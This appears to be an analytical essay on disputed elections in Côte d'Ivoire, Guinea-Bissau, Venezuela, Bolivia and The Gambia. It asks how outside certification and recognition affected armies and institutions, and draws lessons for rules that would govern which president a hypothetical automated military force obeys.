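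The commission's count put Ouattara ahead by about 376,000 votes. The Council cancelled roughly 597,000 votes, about 91% of them for Ouattara, which put Gbagbo ahead by 116,000.

Choi had finished his own count by 2 December. He told the UN Security Council's *6437th meeting* (2010) that he had worked without regard to either national body's methods or results, and that there was only one winner, "by a clear margin". On 3 December, five days after the vote, he certified Ouattara as the winner.

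Gbagbo's supporters had a real legal argument that only the Constitutional Council could declare the final result. Choi replied that he did not have to respect the Council's verdict in all circumstances, because the Ivorian government had accepted a certifier. His reply is reasonable, since a certifier who must agree with the national court adds nothing. But nobody had settled in advance which of the two prevailed, and Théroux-Bénoni wants future mandates to clarify the relationship. This gap would be worse for an automated force than for a diplomat. If the force's instructions had mentioned both the Constitutional Council and the UN certifier, it would have had two valid rulings naming different winners. The human army had the same two rulings, and its commanders stayed with Gbagbo.

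### What happens if every complaint is true

Gbagbo's camp had complained to the Constitutional Council about particular polling stations. To support his ruling, Choi assumed that all the complaints were justified. He removed the results they affected and counted again, and Ouattara still won. Reuters' *Constitutional Council declares incumbent Laurent Gbagbo winner of a presidential poll* (2010) includes Choi's spoken explanation.

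Suppose the winner leads by D votes overall. On the challenged sheets, the winner has w votes and the loser has l. With those sheets gone, the winner stays ahead if

D − (w − l) > 0

In Côte d'Ivoire, Ouattara's lead (D) was about 376,000 votes. To overturn it, Gbagbo needed to challenge tally sheets on which Ouattara's combined lead was larger than that, and Choi calculated that he had not. The Constitutional Council cancelled votes among which Ouattara led by about 492,000. If Choi's test was right, the Council must have cancelled many votes that Gbagbo's side had never challenged.

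The test is strong because it resolves every doubt the loser has raised in his favor. The certifier doesn't have to find out within days whether gunmen threatened voters in a village, and the loser can't object that a foreign official dismissed his evidence. A person or computer with the tally sheets and the list of complaints can repeat the sum. Choi did not make that possible on 3 December, however, because his statement that day gave no vote totals of his own and he did not explain his methods publicly until 8 December.

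The test would miss some kinds of cheating. If the officials at a polling station sign a false count and nobody complains, every copy of the sheet agrees and it stays in the tally. Removing sheets also can't recover the votes of people who were too frightened to cast them. Globalnyt's *FNs mand i Elfenbenskysten* reports that Choi addressed that concern separately, by citing UN records of fewer violent acts in the north than in the west.

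A losing candidate could also defeat the test by challenging every sheet from his rival's strongholds, because removing them all would always reverse the result. Gbagbo's camp did not know beforehand exactly how Choi would proceed, and Théroux-Bénoni argues that discretion about the details helped protect a fragile compromise. Programmers, officers and lawyers would all have to see a force's rule of obedience, so it would be harder to keep secret, and politicians would learn how many sheets they needed to challenge.

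Choi later ran a second test, in which he discarded every sheet from the disputed departments that Gbagbo's representatives had not signed. The outcome did not change significantly. This test is harder to manipulate because representatives sign or refuse to sign on election night, before anyone knows how many sheets their candidate needs to exclude. A party that planned ahead could still tell its representatives in hostile areas not to sign.

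In close elections, both tests may fail to give an answer. In the invented election, the court annuls 300,000 votes, which turns the challenger's lead of 80,000 into a deficit of 40,000. If the incumbent had formally challenged all the districts where those votes were cast, removing them would change the winner, so the certifier would have to investigate the complaints one by one and might never finish.

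### Guinea-Bissau loses its tally sheets

Observers approved of Guinea-Bissau's election of 23 November 2025, but it had no outside certifier. On 26 November the heads of the African Union, ECOWAS and West African Elders Forum missions noted that voting had ended in an orderly and peaceful way and that both leading candidates had just promised to accept the will of the people (*Joint Statement By the Heads of the African Union Election Observation Mission*, AllAfrica, 2025). The army took power the same day. JURIST reported that the officers said they were preventing electoral manipulation but did not explain where their suspicions came from.

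Guinea-Bissau's electoral commission was due to publish provisional results on 27 November. According to Lusa's *Guinea-Bissau* (2025), armed, hooded men raided its offices on the 26th and took computers, documents and some of the tally records. The commission also lost the server holding its national counting software. Its spokesman said on 2 December that it had no regional counting records and could not complete the electoral process. TRT Afrika's *Guinea-Bissau says can't publish election results because 'all vote sheets destroyed'* (2025) reports him saying that the sheets from the capital had survived, but those alone could not settle a national result.

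ECOWAS leaders met the day after the raid and demanded that the coup leaders let the national commission declare the results "without delay" (ECOWAS, *Extraordinary Session of the Mediation and Security Council*, 2025). The African Union made the same demand. By then the commission no longer had the means to declare the results, as it told a visiting ECOWAS delegation on 1 December.

Goodluck Jonathan, the former Nigerian president who led the Elders Forum mission, thought the regional bodies could establish who won themselves. In TheCable's *Jonathan*, he says that African Union and ECOWAS officials were present in all the regions when the results were collated, so they had the figures and "must announce the results". He also called the takeover a "ceremonial coup" because President Embaló had announced it himself and kept telephoning journalists while supposedly under arrest. Newsday (2025)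 noted that most members of the junta's new government were allies of Embaló.

If Jonathan was right, the two organisations held roughly the figures that Choi's 19 regional agents had given him. Those would have been enough to say who led in the regional totals, but testing complaints requires the sheets from individual polling stations. Neither organisation had a mandate to count, and announcing a winner from observers' notes would have made future governments more reluctant to let observers in. The alternative, however, was to let whoever ordered the raid decide that the election had no result.

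The regional bodies vouched for the election but chose not to name the winner. On 14 December the region's leaders took note of reports that the vote had been free, transparent and peaceful, without saying who had won (ECOWAS, 2025).

The replacement election has not happened either. In December 2025 the junta adopted a charter that promised a vote within a year and barred the interim president and prime minister from standing, according to International IDEA's *Guinea-Bissau* (2025). The charter also provided for new electoral officials. On the same day, the junta dissolved the body that oversaw the judiciary. Ten days before the vote was due, the transitional president, General Horta Inta-a, postponed it to 2028. ABC News' *Guinea-Bissau’s military junta postpones elections until 2028* (2026) reports that he said the technical, material and financial conditions for a credible vote were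 missing.

ECOWAS offered to help with those difficulties to shorten the timetable, and urged the junta to work with Senegal as mediator, Xinhua reported. The chair of the African Union Commission asked for a new date on 30 November, according to Executive Digest's *Guiné-Bissau* (2026). RTP's *Guiné-Bissau. Candidato que reivindicou vitória insta militares a publicarem resultados eleitorais* (2026), published the day before the postponement, reported however that Embaló's rival Fernando Dias was still asking the military to make it possible to proclaim the 2025 results.

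The raiders needed to reach only one building. If each polling station had sent a sealed copy of its sheet, or even a photograph, abroad on election night, the raid would have been much less useful. A force that waits for a national commission to announce the winner also needs an instruction in case the commission loses its records, because otherwise a burglary can leave the presidency undecided indefinitely.

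### Venezuela and the copies outside the government's control

Venezuela's opposition had prepared for this danger before the presidential election of 28 July 2024. The country's voting machines print a tally sheet when the polls close, and party witnesses are entitled to a copy. Volunteers for the opposition candidate, Edmundo González, collected these copies across the country, scanned them and put them online within days.

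The National Electoral Council had meanwhile declared President Nicolás Maduro re-elected. Its first bulletin gave him 5,150,092 votes out of 10,058,774, González 4,445,978 and the other candidates 462,704. Each figure is the whole number closest to a round percentage of the total (51.2%, 44.2% and 4.6%). Real counts almost never fit this pattern, which suggests that someone started with the percentages and calculated the votes from them. The council blamed a cyberattack for delays and never published results by polling station.

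The opposition eventually posted 25,073 sheets out of 30,026, or 83.5%. González had about 7.3 million votes on these sheets and Maduro had 3.3 million. A version of Choi's test can account for the missing sheets. The posted sheets averaged about 434 votes each, so at the same rate the other 4,953 would have held around 2.15 million. Even if all of those votes had gone to Maduro, he would have lost by more than 1.8 million.

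The opposition could still have forged the sheets, as the government alleged. The Associated Press extracted the data from almost 24,000 of the images and found that González had about half a million more votes on those alone than the electoral council had credited to Maduro nationwide. This confirmed the opposition's addition but not that the sheets were genuine. A panel of UN experts, whom the government had invited, found that every sheet in a small sample had the security features of an original. The Carter Center, an American organisation that had observed the vote by invitation, concluded that the election could not be considered democratic. Its head of mission, Jennie Lincoln, later showed original sheets to the OAS Permanent Council and said that González had won. The government could have exposed any forgeries by publishing its own set. Instead, the Supreme Court, which was friendly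 to Maduro, confirmed his victory in August without releasing the figures.

This was better public evidence than Choi had offered in December 2010, but no outside body had a mandate to rule on it. On 31 July 2024 the OAS Permanent Council voted on a resolution that asked Venezuela to publish the results from each polling station and allow independent verification. The resolution did not name a winner. It failed by one vote, with 17 states in favor, none against, 11 abstaining, including Brazil and Colombia, and five absent. On 16 August the Council agreed by consensus to call for publication again, but Maduro ignored the call.

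Brazil and Colombia were trying to keep a channel open to Maduro, so their abstentions didn't necessarily reflect doubt about the numbers. This matters for a rule of obedience because volunteers with scanners can establish a result to a high standard, while the diplomats who receive it may have other reasons for not acknowledging it. An automated force that waited for an OAS ruling would have gone on obeying Maduro. One that could check the tally sheets itself might have concluded that González won, but then its own software, and whoever wrote it, would have been the certifier.

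### Bolivia and the audit of 2019

Bolivia's government gave an outside body the power to examine its election, but a bitter dispute still followed. President Evo Morales stood for a fourth term on 20 October 2019. To avoid a run-off, he needed either more than half the votes, or at least 40% with a lead of ten percentage points. A quick unofficial count stopped that evening with about 84% of the tally sheets in and Morales ahead by 7.9 points. When it resumed the next day, with 95% in, his lead was just over ten points.

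OAS observers immediately said that the change in the trend was drastic and hard to explain, and protests spread. The final official count gave Morales 47.08% and his rival Carlos Mesa 36.51%, a lead of 10.57 points. Morales clearly had more votes than Mesa, and the dispute was about the last half-point or so of his lead, around 35,000 votes out of 6.1 million.

Morales agreed to an OAS audit and promised to accept its findings. On 10 November the auditors announced that they could not validate the result and recommended a new election. They reported undeclared computer servers, forged signatures and a late rise in Morales's vote that they considered statistically unlikely. Morales said he would call a new vote. Police units had already mutinied, and later that day the commander of the armed forces, General Williams Kaliman, publicly suggested that Morales resign. Morales resigned within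 hours and left for Mexico.

The audit gave Kaliman no grounds for this. It had called for another election, and Morales's existing term ran until January 2020. A finding that an election was invalid does not remove the sitting president. An automated force would need explicit instructions on this point, because otherwise it could wrongly treat the presidency as vacant after an election was rejected.

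Later research has cast serious doubt on the statistical part of the audit. In *Do Shifts in Late-Counted Votes Signal Fraud?* (2022), Nicolás Idrobo, Dorothy Kronick and Francisco Rodríguez reanalysed the count and found that differences between regions and between town and country explained most of the drift towards Morales, because places that favoured him tended to report later. The OAS had also found a sudden jump near the end of the count. The three researchers traced this to an unsuitable statistical method and a coding error, and when they corrected both, the jump disappeared.

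They did not claim the election was clean. Gerardo de Icaza, who headed the OAS's electoral observation department, replied that statistics could neither prove nor disprove fraud and that the case rested on falsified tally sheets and hidden computer systems. He was right that the documentary evidence has to be judged separately. But the observers had voiced alarm about the trend the day after the vote, before auditing anything. This shaped how Bolivians understood what followed and publicly committed the OAS to a suspicion that its own auditors then had to assess.

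In their final report, the auditors identified 226 tally sheets that they thought showed one person filling in results for several polling stations. Bolivia's sheets held about 178 valid votes on average, so these would account for roughly 40,000 votes, close to the 35,000 by which Morales avoided a run-off. The decision would therefore have depended on how the certifier treated each suspect sheet. The defensible ruling was that nobody could tell whether Morales had won outright. A certifier needs to be able to say that without anyone taking it to mean that he had lost.

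### A checklist for accepting a ruling

An automated force should not accept an outside body's word on who won merely because the body is respected. These five conditions would let its designers, and the public, check whether a ruling deserves to count:

- The government must have consented before the campaign began, in national law, as Gbagbo did in 2008. The law should also state whether the certifier or the national court prevails if they disagree, and prevent a government from withdrawing its consent once the campaign is under way.
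- The certifier needs a signed copy of the tally sheet from every polling station, sent on election night and stored outside the country. Party agents should keep copies too, so that nobody has to trust the certifier's set.
- The certifier must add up the votes without relying on national totals, and check a random sample of sheets against figures that its own staff read at the polling stations. If it publishes the images, others can repeat the count.
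- A ruling should state the winner's margin in votes after removing every sheet that the loser challenged before a fixed deadline. If that margin is negative, the certifier should have to explain which complaints it rejected and why, or announce that it cannot name a winner.
- The ruling has to arrive before the sitting president's term ends. Choi needed five days. Most constitutions leave several weeks between the vote and the handover, and during that time the force still has an undisputed president to obey. In Côte d'Ivoire it would not have had one, because Gbagbo's elected term had run out in 2005.

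## Whether soldiers follow outside recognition

The Gambia offers the best evidence that an army will abandon a president once outside bodies recognise his rival, though the order of events suggests that the threat of foreign troops influenced the army more than statements of recognition did. In January 2017 the army chief refused to fight for Yahya Jammeh, who had lost an election, and accepted the winner, Adama Barrow, as commander-in-chief. By then ECOWAS, the African Union and the United Nations had all sided with Barrow, and West African governments had committed 7,000 troops to an operation against a country with perhaps 2,500 soldiers at most.

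### The Gambia, December 2016 to January 2017

On the morning after Gambia's election of 1 December 2016, before the results were out, the heads of the army, the police and the intelligence agency went to Jammeh's office and advised him to be ready to concede. CNBC Africa attributes this account to a politician in Barrow's coalition and to political and security sources. Many soldiers had voted in uniform at polling stations beside their barracks, and the results from those stations favoured Barrow. No outside body had ruled on the election yet, so the security chiefs cannot have been following an outside ruling.

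Jammeh conceded the same day in a telephone call to Barrow, which state television broadcast. ECOWAS, the African Union and the UN endorsed the result within hours. General Ousman Badjie, the chief of defence staff, pledged allegiance to Barrow, according to Barrow's spokeswoman.

On 7 December a leading member of Barrow's coalition told the *Guardian* that the new government would prosecute Jammeh within a year. Hartmann (2017) notes in *ECOWAS and the Restoration of Democracy in The Gambia* that many observers think this changed Jammeh's mind. On 5 December the electoral commission had corrected a tallying error, which left Barrow ahead by 43.3% to 39.6%. Jammeh rejected the result on 9 December, citing irregularities, and Badjie sided with him again. Troops appeared on the streets of the capital, Banjul, on 10 December, and the army occupied the commission's offices on 13 December.

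On 12 December the African Union's Peace and Security Council promised "all necessary measures" to make Jammeh comply with the election result. The ECOWAS heads of state made the same promise on 17 December and put standby forces on alert, and the UN Security Council commended ECOWAS on 21 December. Badjie knew that ECOWAS had threatened to invade. Early in January he still pledged the armed forces' "unflinching loyalty and support" to Jammeh in a letter to a pro-government newspaper, Starr FM reported.

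On 13 January the AU Peace and Security Council declared the election result inviolable and said it would stop recognising Jammeh as president on 19 January. ECOWAS's military chiefs met the next day to plan an intervention. On 18 January troops, most of them Senegalese, moved towards the border, and a naval blockade began with Nigerian help. Late that evening, with Jammeh's term due to end at midnight, Badjie told people in a hotel restaurant that he loved his men and would not risk their lives in a "stupid fight", according to witnesses cited by Dawn.

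Barrow took the oath of office on the afternoon of 19 January at the Gambian embassy in Dakar, Senegal. AFP's *Barrow demands army loyalty after swearing in, Senegal troops enter Gambia* (2017) reports that in his speech he ordered the chief of defence staff and senior officers to show their loyalty "without any delay", and all soldiers to stay in their barracks. He said anyone carrying a firearm without his permission would count as a rebel. The UN Security Council backed ECOWAS's efforts that evening. Regional troops entered The Gambia from three sides, then stopped so that mediators could make a last attempt.

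Cocks and Farge (2017), in *West African military halt Gambia operation, issue Jammeh deadline*, describe Badjie smiling as he made his way through a celebrating crowd in Banjul. On 20 January, according to Gulf Times, he told Reuters that he recognised Barrow as commander-in-chief and that his men would welcome the regional force with flowers and a cup of tea. Jammeh flew into exile the next day.

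### What changed the army chief's mind

| Date | Whom Badjie backed | Whom outside bodies recognised as the winner | Regional troops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December | Barrow | Barrow | None |
| 10 December to early January | Jammeh | Barrow | Threatened from 17 December |
| 18 January | Refused to fight for Jammeh | Barrow | Moving to the border |
| 20 January | Barrow | Barrow | Inside the country |

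Badjie changed sides three times in seven weeks while the outside verdict on the election stayed the same, so the verdict alone cannot explain the changes. In December he shifted when Jammeh did, first towards Barrow and then away from him. He changed back to Barrow's side in January, when foreign soldiers moved in.

Hartmann concludes that the regime gave way only when an invasion became credible. The most recent assessment, *#The Gambia Has Decided* (Tchie, Llorens Zabala and Chacha, 2025), also finds that ECOWAS's "visible and robust intervention" was decisive. According to The African Courier's *Gambia*, the commander of Nigeria's air contingent claimed that Jammeh would have fought if regional air power had not intimidated him, though an air force officer has an obvious interest in that explanation.

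Jammeh's term also expired on the night of 18 January, however. Badjie later gave this as his reason in an interview with Wally, published as *Ousman Bargie, Former Chief of Defense Staff of the Gambia Armed Forces* (the newspaper spells his surname differently). He argued that Barrow was only president-elect until he took the oath, and that Jammeh would have ceased to be president on 19 January in any case. If that was his reason, he was following the constitution's timetable and not the African Union or the invaders. The dates fit, so his explanation deserves some weight, but not much. A general who was only waiting for a term to end had no need to pledge "unflinching loyalty", and his troops had no reason to occupy the electoral commission. Badjie also said in the interview that the regional force crossed the border four days after Jammeh left, but Reuters had reported it in the country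 two days before he left.

Other defections may also have influenced him. The vice-president resigned on 18 January, and by the next day half of the 19-member cabinet had left. A navy lieutenant fled to Senegal after refusing orders to fight the regional force, according to The Point's *Navy officer escapes arrest after refusing to fight Ecowas troops* (2017). The Associated Press (2017) relayed a Senegalese radio report that 30 Gambian soldiers had crossed the border to join that force.

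The most important defectors were two battalion commanders, who withdrew their men from the streets when Jammeh's term ended and went over to ECOWAS. The source is an opinion article, Fair Observer's *Gambian Security Forces Take a Gamble* (2017), whose author wanted Barrow to purge Badjie and relied partly on a former captain's Facebook post. But Badjie accused the two men of desertion at a press conference on 21 January, so they had evidently left. They seem to have done so a few hours after Badjie's remark in the restaurant, so they probably did not prompt it.

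A simple calculation shows how these influences work together. Suppose a soldier thinks the incumbent will fall with probability p. If he defects and the incumbent survives, he pays a cost D, such as prison. If he stays loyal and the incumbent falls, he pays a cost L, such as losing his job or standing trial. He does better to defect if

pL > (1 − p)D

which means that p must be greater than D/(D + L). If D is nine times as large as L, he has to be more than 90% sure that the incumbent will fall. If the rival president threatens to treat holdouts as rebels and this triples L, 75% is enough.

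In December, D was high for Gambian soldiers. *Gambia Crisis Heightens as New President Inaugurated* (Wormington, 2017) reports that Jammeh had been arresting officers he considered disloyal since the election. L was low for anyone who doubted that Barrow would take office. A statement from the African Union could raise p only if soldiers expected something to follow from it. Foreign troops raised p directly, and every defection then raised it further for the soldiers who remained. Barrow's order on 19 January raised L, as did a warning two days earlier from the opposition's spokesman, Halifa Sallah, that anyone serving a president whose term had expired would count as a rebel (Phatey, 2017, *ECOWAS troops to escort Gambia’s president-elect to be sworn-in*).

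Recognition probably helped soldiers coordinate. Dwyer (2023) argues in *The Role of Unpredictability in Maintaining Control of the Security Forces* that Jammeh had controlled his forces by keeping them uncertain. An officer who wanted to switch sides therefore could not easily tell whether his colleagues would join him. The African Union announced six days ahead that Jammeh would stop being president on 19 January, the date set by the constitution, and ECOWAS planned around the same date. Every soldier knew when the change was supposed to happen and knew that the others had heard it too. They had already seen from the results at the barracks polling stations which way many of their comrades leaned.

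Recognition also helped bring in foreign troops. Paul Williams, a scholar of peacekeeping, writes in *A New African Model of Coercion?* (The Global Observatory, 2017) that the early endorsement of Barrow's victory produced unusual unity in ECOWAS and the African Union. As a recognised president, Barrow could also ask for help, so the intervening states could say that the Gambian government had invited them. Williams knew of no earlier case in which foreign forces had installed an elected president who had not yet governed.

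He doubts that the same conditions will recur. The Gambia is tiny and Senegal surrounds it on land. Senegal's government had its own grievance against Jammeh, who had long supported rebels in its southern region of Casamance. Few of the region's presidents liked him, and he had conceded defeat on television. Mediators also let him leave with much of his wealth.

ECOWAS's standby force depends on coalitions of members willing to supply troops, and its deployments often reflect those members' political agendas, according to SWP's *The ECOWAS Counter-Terrorism Force*. ECOWAS did not assemble an invasion force after Guinea-Bissau's coup in November 2025, and the officers who led it stayed in power.

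Careers also mattered. In December 2016, Maggie Dwyer wrote in African Arguments' *Gambia* that promotion in the army depended on faithfulness to Jammeh and that soldiers feared a new president would bring investigations into past abuses. She predicted that only mass protests or a foreign intervention would truly test their loyalty. Barrow at first kept Badjie as army chief, Africanews (2017) reported, perhaps as a reward for the bloodless ending. DW's *Gambia's army chief sacked* reports that Barrow replaced Badjie and ten other senior officers a few weeks later, and that Badjie left for a diplomatic post.

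Badjie never controlled all of the country's armed men. He told Wally that the presidential guard often acted without his knowledge, on orders directly from Jammeh. A different general, Saul Badjie, was preparing for war. Sillah's *Saul Badjie laid war plans during impasse* reports later testimony to a truth commission by Captain Bubacarr Bah, an explosives expert. Bah said Saul Badjie ordered him to plant charges at places including fuel stations, and that he refused because the citizens had already decided who should govern. Bah was apologising for torture at the same hearing, so he had reason to present himself well.

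The regular army's neutrality helped the election's winner in The Gambia because 7,000 foreign troops were ready to act for him. Without them, the army's neutrality would have left Jammeh with the only troops willing to fight. Davidson raises a similar objection to machines that stand down in a crisis.

### Côte d'Ivoire's army after certification

After Côte d'Ivoire's 2010 election, Alassane Ouattara was in the same position as Barrow in 2016, with a stronger ruling in his favour. The UN's envoy certified his victory on 3 December 2010, and ECOWAS, the African Union and most of the world's governments recognised him within weeks. The army's chief of staff, General Philippe Mangou, and his fellow commanders nevertheless pledged allegiance to the defeated president, Laurent Gbagbo. Ouattara had to run his government from a hotel in Abidjan, guarded by UN peacekeepers.

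On 24 December 2010, ECOWAS threatened to use force, but it never sent an army. The Ivorian army was well trained, had militias on its side and had spent years in armed conflict, so defeating it would have taken a large force. Hartmann adds that Nigeria did not want to risk its soldiers when France already had troops in the country, and that Ghana more or less openly refused to take part. Gbagbo had allies in Angola and South Africa, and he warned that the several hundred thousand West African immigrants living in Côte d'Ivoire would be the first victims of an invasion.

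In the calculation above, p stayed low. Ivorian soldiers also had a particular reason to fear losing, because the northern rebels they had faced across a ceasefire line for eight years backed Ouattara. Even the regional central bank's decision to cut Gbagbo off from the state's accounts did not persuade the commanders to switch sides.

Soldiers began to abandon Gbagbo when an opposing army approached. At the end of March 2011 the former rebels, now fighting for Ouattara, swept south and reached Abidjan within days. Mangou took refuge in the South African ambassador's residence, the head of the gendarmerie changed sides, and many soldiers deserted. A core of troops and militias loyal to Gbagbo kept fighting. UN and French helicopters attacked their heavy weapons, and Ouattara's forces captured Gbagbo on 11 April. Mangou and other generals pledged loyalty to Ouattara the next day. By then,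 four months had passed since the certificate was issued, and about 3,000 people had died.

Certification may have made the war more likely. Novosseloff (2018), in *The Many Lives of a Peacekeeping Mission*, judges that it helped make armed confrontation inevitable, though she credits it with binding everyone involved to the result and helping to preserve the unity of both the country and the Security Council. Certifying a winner makes compromise harder. In Kenya, where nobody could establish who had won the election of December 2007, mediators persuaded both candidates to share power. Ouattara had little reason to share power, and foreign governments that had recognised him could hardly press him to do so.

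In the same country's previous presidential election, in October 2000, General Robert Guéï, who had come to power in a coup, lost to Gbagbo by 37% to 59.4% but declared himself the winner. Gbagbo's supporters filled the streets, the security forces shifted their allegiance to him even though no outside body had certified the result, and Guéï fled. The soldiers could see from the crowds that Guéï would fall. In 2010 the evidence that Ouattara had won was better, but it consisted of tally sheets at the UN's headquarters, and no comparable uprising in the capital persuaded the army that Gbagbo would fall.

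### Venezuela's army and Juan Guaidó

On 23 January 2019 Juan Guaidó, the president of Venezuela's National Assembly, declared himself the country's interim president. He had not stood in a presidential election, but he argued that President Nicolás Maduro's re-election in 2018 had been invalid, so the office was vacant and the constitution passed it to the head of the legislature. The United States recognised him the same day, and more than 50 governments eventually did so. In April the OAS Permanent Council accepted his envoy as Venezuela's representative.

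The army stayed with Maduro. The defence minister, General Vladimir Padrino López, declared his support the day after Guaidó's announcement. Guaidó's allies offered an amnesty to soldiers who helped remove Maduro, and on 23 February they tried to bring aid trucks across the Colombian border, hoping that troops would refuse to block them. Several hundred soldiers and police officers fled to Colombia over the following weeks, but no major unit changed sides.

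Guaidó tried again on 30 April. He appeared at dawn beside a Caracas air base with a small group of soldiers and called on the armed forces to rise. American officials said afterwards that Padrino, the chief justice and the commander of the presidential guard had agreed to abandon Maduro and then backed out. These officials wanted to sow distrust around Maduro, so their claim may be false. If it is true, each of the three was waiting for the others to move, as Singh's account of coups would predict. The head of the intelligence service did break with Maduro that day and had to flee the country.

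Venezuelan officers had a lot to lose by abandoning Maduro. They held posts in the oil company and in food distribution, some faced American criminal charges, and a counter-intelligence service trained with Cuban help watched the ranks for disloyalty. Guaidó offered them an amnesty, but it was worth little to them because he did not control the courts. The United States repeatedly said that all options were on the table, but no army gathered at the border as one had in Senegal, while Russia, China and Cuba continued to support Maduro. Opposition legislators voted to end Guaidó's interim government in December 2022.

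Even after American forces captured Maduro in January 2026, Venezuela's military leaders did not act on the 2024 election result. They accepted his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, as acting president, although the published tally sheets showed that Edmundo González had won.

Guaidó's failure is weaker evidence against certification than Ouattara's. A Venezuelan officer could believe in good faith that Guaidó had no right to the presidency, because his claim rested on a disputed reading of the constitution and no outside body had certified that he had won an election. The episode is a bigger problem for a rule that counts how many governments recognise a claimant, because more than 50 recognised Guaidó even though nobody had voted for him in a presidential election.

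In 2009 the Honduran army likewise ignored the OAS's demand for the ousted president's return. In these cases, large numbers of commanders deserted an incumbent only when a hostile army was about to arrive or when crowds made it obvious that he would lose power.

### What the coup statistics show

Several scholars have tested whether regional rules deter coups, and so whether soldiers in general pay attention to what outside bodies will accept. This differs from the question a designer needs to answer, because an officer who decides not to start a coup is not choosing between two claimants. The usual definition of a coup also excludes an incumbent who refuses to leave, so the counts omit Jammeh and Gbagbo.

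Souaré (2014), in *The African Union as a norm entrepreneur on military coups d’état*, counted 88 successful military coups in Africa between 1952 and 2012. Of these, 63 came before 1990, 15 between 1990 and the Lomé Declaration of July 2000, and 10 afterwards. The average fell from about 1.7 a year in the first period to 1.4 in the second and 0.8 in the third. Souaré credits the African Union's policy for the decline, with help from regional organisations, foreign partners and "other factors".

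The numbers are small, so the drop after Lomé could be due to chance. If the underlying rate had stayed the same from 1990 to 2012, a drop at least this large would occur about one time in nine. Measuring coups per country would make the long decline look steeper, since Africa had few independent states in the 1950s.

In *Combating Coups D'État In Africa, 1950–2014*, Powell, Lasley and Schiel (2016) studied whether the threat of sanctions deters coup plotters. They found a meaningful decline in coup activity associated with the African Union, more pronounced than the decline at the end of the Cold War. It was no weaker in countries where they expected the Union to lack leverage.

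The decline was just as large where the Union has little leverage. This could mean that officers care about being outcasts even when the Union cannot hurt them materially, in which case recognition has some force of its own. It could also mean that something other than the Union caused the decline.

Wobig's *Defending Democracy with International Law* (2015) looked beyond Africa at organisations whose rules punish members for abandoning democracy, and found that such rules made coup attempts against democratic governments less likely. But states choose which organisations to join and which rules to adopt, and governments that feel safe from their own armies may be more willing to sign.

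Thyne and colleagues' *Even Generals Need Friends* (2018) bears more directly on obedience because it covers what happens after a coup succeeds. The new ruler has to build a coalition, and uncommitted officers and officials watch how others react before they join. Hostile reactions from abroad should make them hesitate, and in the study, regimes that faced such reactions tended to be shorter-lived. But cause and effect are hard to separate. Foreign governments condemn a shaky junta more freely than one they expect to last, so some of the condemned regimes would have fallen early anyway.

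The African Union's rules are only one possible explanation for the decline in coups. During the Cold War, whoever held the capital could usually find a superpower willing to recognise him. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western donors could tie their aid to democratic reform, and competitive elections spread across Africa. These changes came in the decade before the Lomé Declaration or during the Union's early years. Coups also became rarer in Latin America and the Middle East, where the Union's rules do not apply.

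These studies all use data from before 2020, and coup attempts in Africa rose sharply after that. *African coups in the COVID-19 era* (March 2023) tracks the share of African states that had experienced a coup attempt in the previous two years. That share peaked at nearly 30% in the 1960s, fell below 2% in 2018, and was back up to 13% by the end of 2022. Officers made 11 attempts between August 2020 and November 2022, and seven succeeded. The countries affected were disproportionately poor and had usually had recent coups. The article found relatively little evidence that one coup had directly set off another.

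The African Charter took effect in 2012 and made the written rules stricter during this period, so their wording cannot have been what held officers back. Soldiers may have been responding to the likelihood of enforcement. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Revisiting Coup Contagion* takes this view, citing the Union's leniency towards Zimbabwe, Sudan in 2019 and Chad, and adds that juntas can now turn to other backers, such as Russia. But poverty and jihadist violence were also worsening in several of these countries, and nobody has shown how much of the increase in coups a firmer Union would have prevented.

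African presidents whose own survival was at stake have relied on postings and pay to keep soldiers loyal. The institute's commentary describes how Cameroon's president reshuffled senior defence officials within a day of the 2023 coup in Gabon, while Rwanda's retired a dozen generals. After Zimbabwe's army removed Robert Mugabe in 2017, Uganda's president announced a pay rise for his troops.

### What carries over to machines

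A machine does not fear prison, earn a salary or hope for a diplomatic post in Cuba. D and L are therefore both zero in the soldier's calculation, and no value of p will make it change sides. It will keep obeying the same person unless its rules specify when to stop. Without such a rule, an automated Gambian army would still have obeyed Jammeh on 20 January, as it had on 1 December, and would have treated the 7,000 arriving foreign troops as an enemy to fight.

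A designer could instead program the force to obey the outside ruling directly, which would give the ruling a power it has never had over human soldiers. A force programmed to obey the winner certified by the UN would have switched to Ouattara on 3 December 2010, with no march on Abidjan, and that might have saved many lives. One programmed to follow a majority of governments in the Americas might have switched to Guaidó. The historical record cannot settle whether such a rule would work well, because human soldiers have always been able to ignore outside rulings, and they have ignored good ones as well as bad ones.

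The evidence that recognition helps soldiers coordinate is more useful, but it applies mainly to the people around the robots, because identical robots with the same rule do not need to guess what the others will do. Technicians have to decide whether to keep the robots running, officers may hold override codes, and human units will serve beside the robots for a long time yet. If some of these people suspect that their colleagues have already accepted the new president, a public ruling with a date attached could help them all act at once, as 19 January did for Gambian soldiers. The ruling would need to reach them as well as the machines, in terms they could check for themselves.

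Separate automated forces could also follow different authorities. A government might buy its army's drones from one company and its presidential guard's from another, with the first set programmed to accept an ECOWAS ruling and the second to accept only the constitutional court. In a disputed election, the two sets could then obey different presidents, and fear would not make either stand down. Badjie and the presidential guard were in a similar position in January 2017, but the men on both sides could see the Senegalese army coming and decide not to fight.

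## How outside recognition can give foreign states leverage

An army can ignore a foreign statement about who won an election, but a bank account or a computer system accepts instructions only from people on an authorised list. Foreign recognition has helped decide who was on such a list at a West African central bank and a London vault. Both cases resemble an automated force more closely than the Gambian army did, and both gave outsiders leverage over a country's internal struggle.

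### The West African central bank

Côte d'Ivoire shares a currency, the CFA franc, with seven other countries. Their common central bank, the BCEAO, is based in Dakar, has branches in the member states, and holds the governments' accounts. In December 2010, Gbagbo and Ouattara both claimed the right to draw on Côte d'Ivoire's accounts.

The currency union's ministers met in Bissau on 23 December, 20 days after Choi had certified Ouattara's victory. Their communiqué, printed in BCEAO's *Note d'information* (2010), cites the recognition of Ouattara by the UN, the African Union and ECOWAS without discussing the vote itself. It orders the central bank to let only representatives of the "legitimate government" move money in the country's accounts. In effect, the ministers made whom the bank obeyed depend on recognition by three outside bodies. A BBC report on MyJoyOnline explained that the measure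 would make it hard for Gbagbo to pay his soldiers, and Arab News reported that Ouattara's allies hoped for mass defections.

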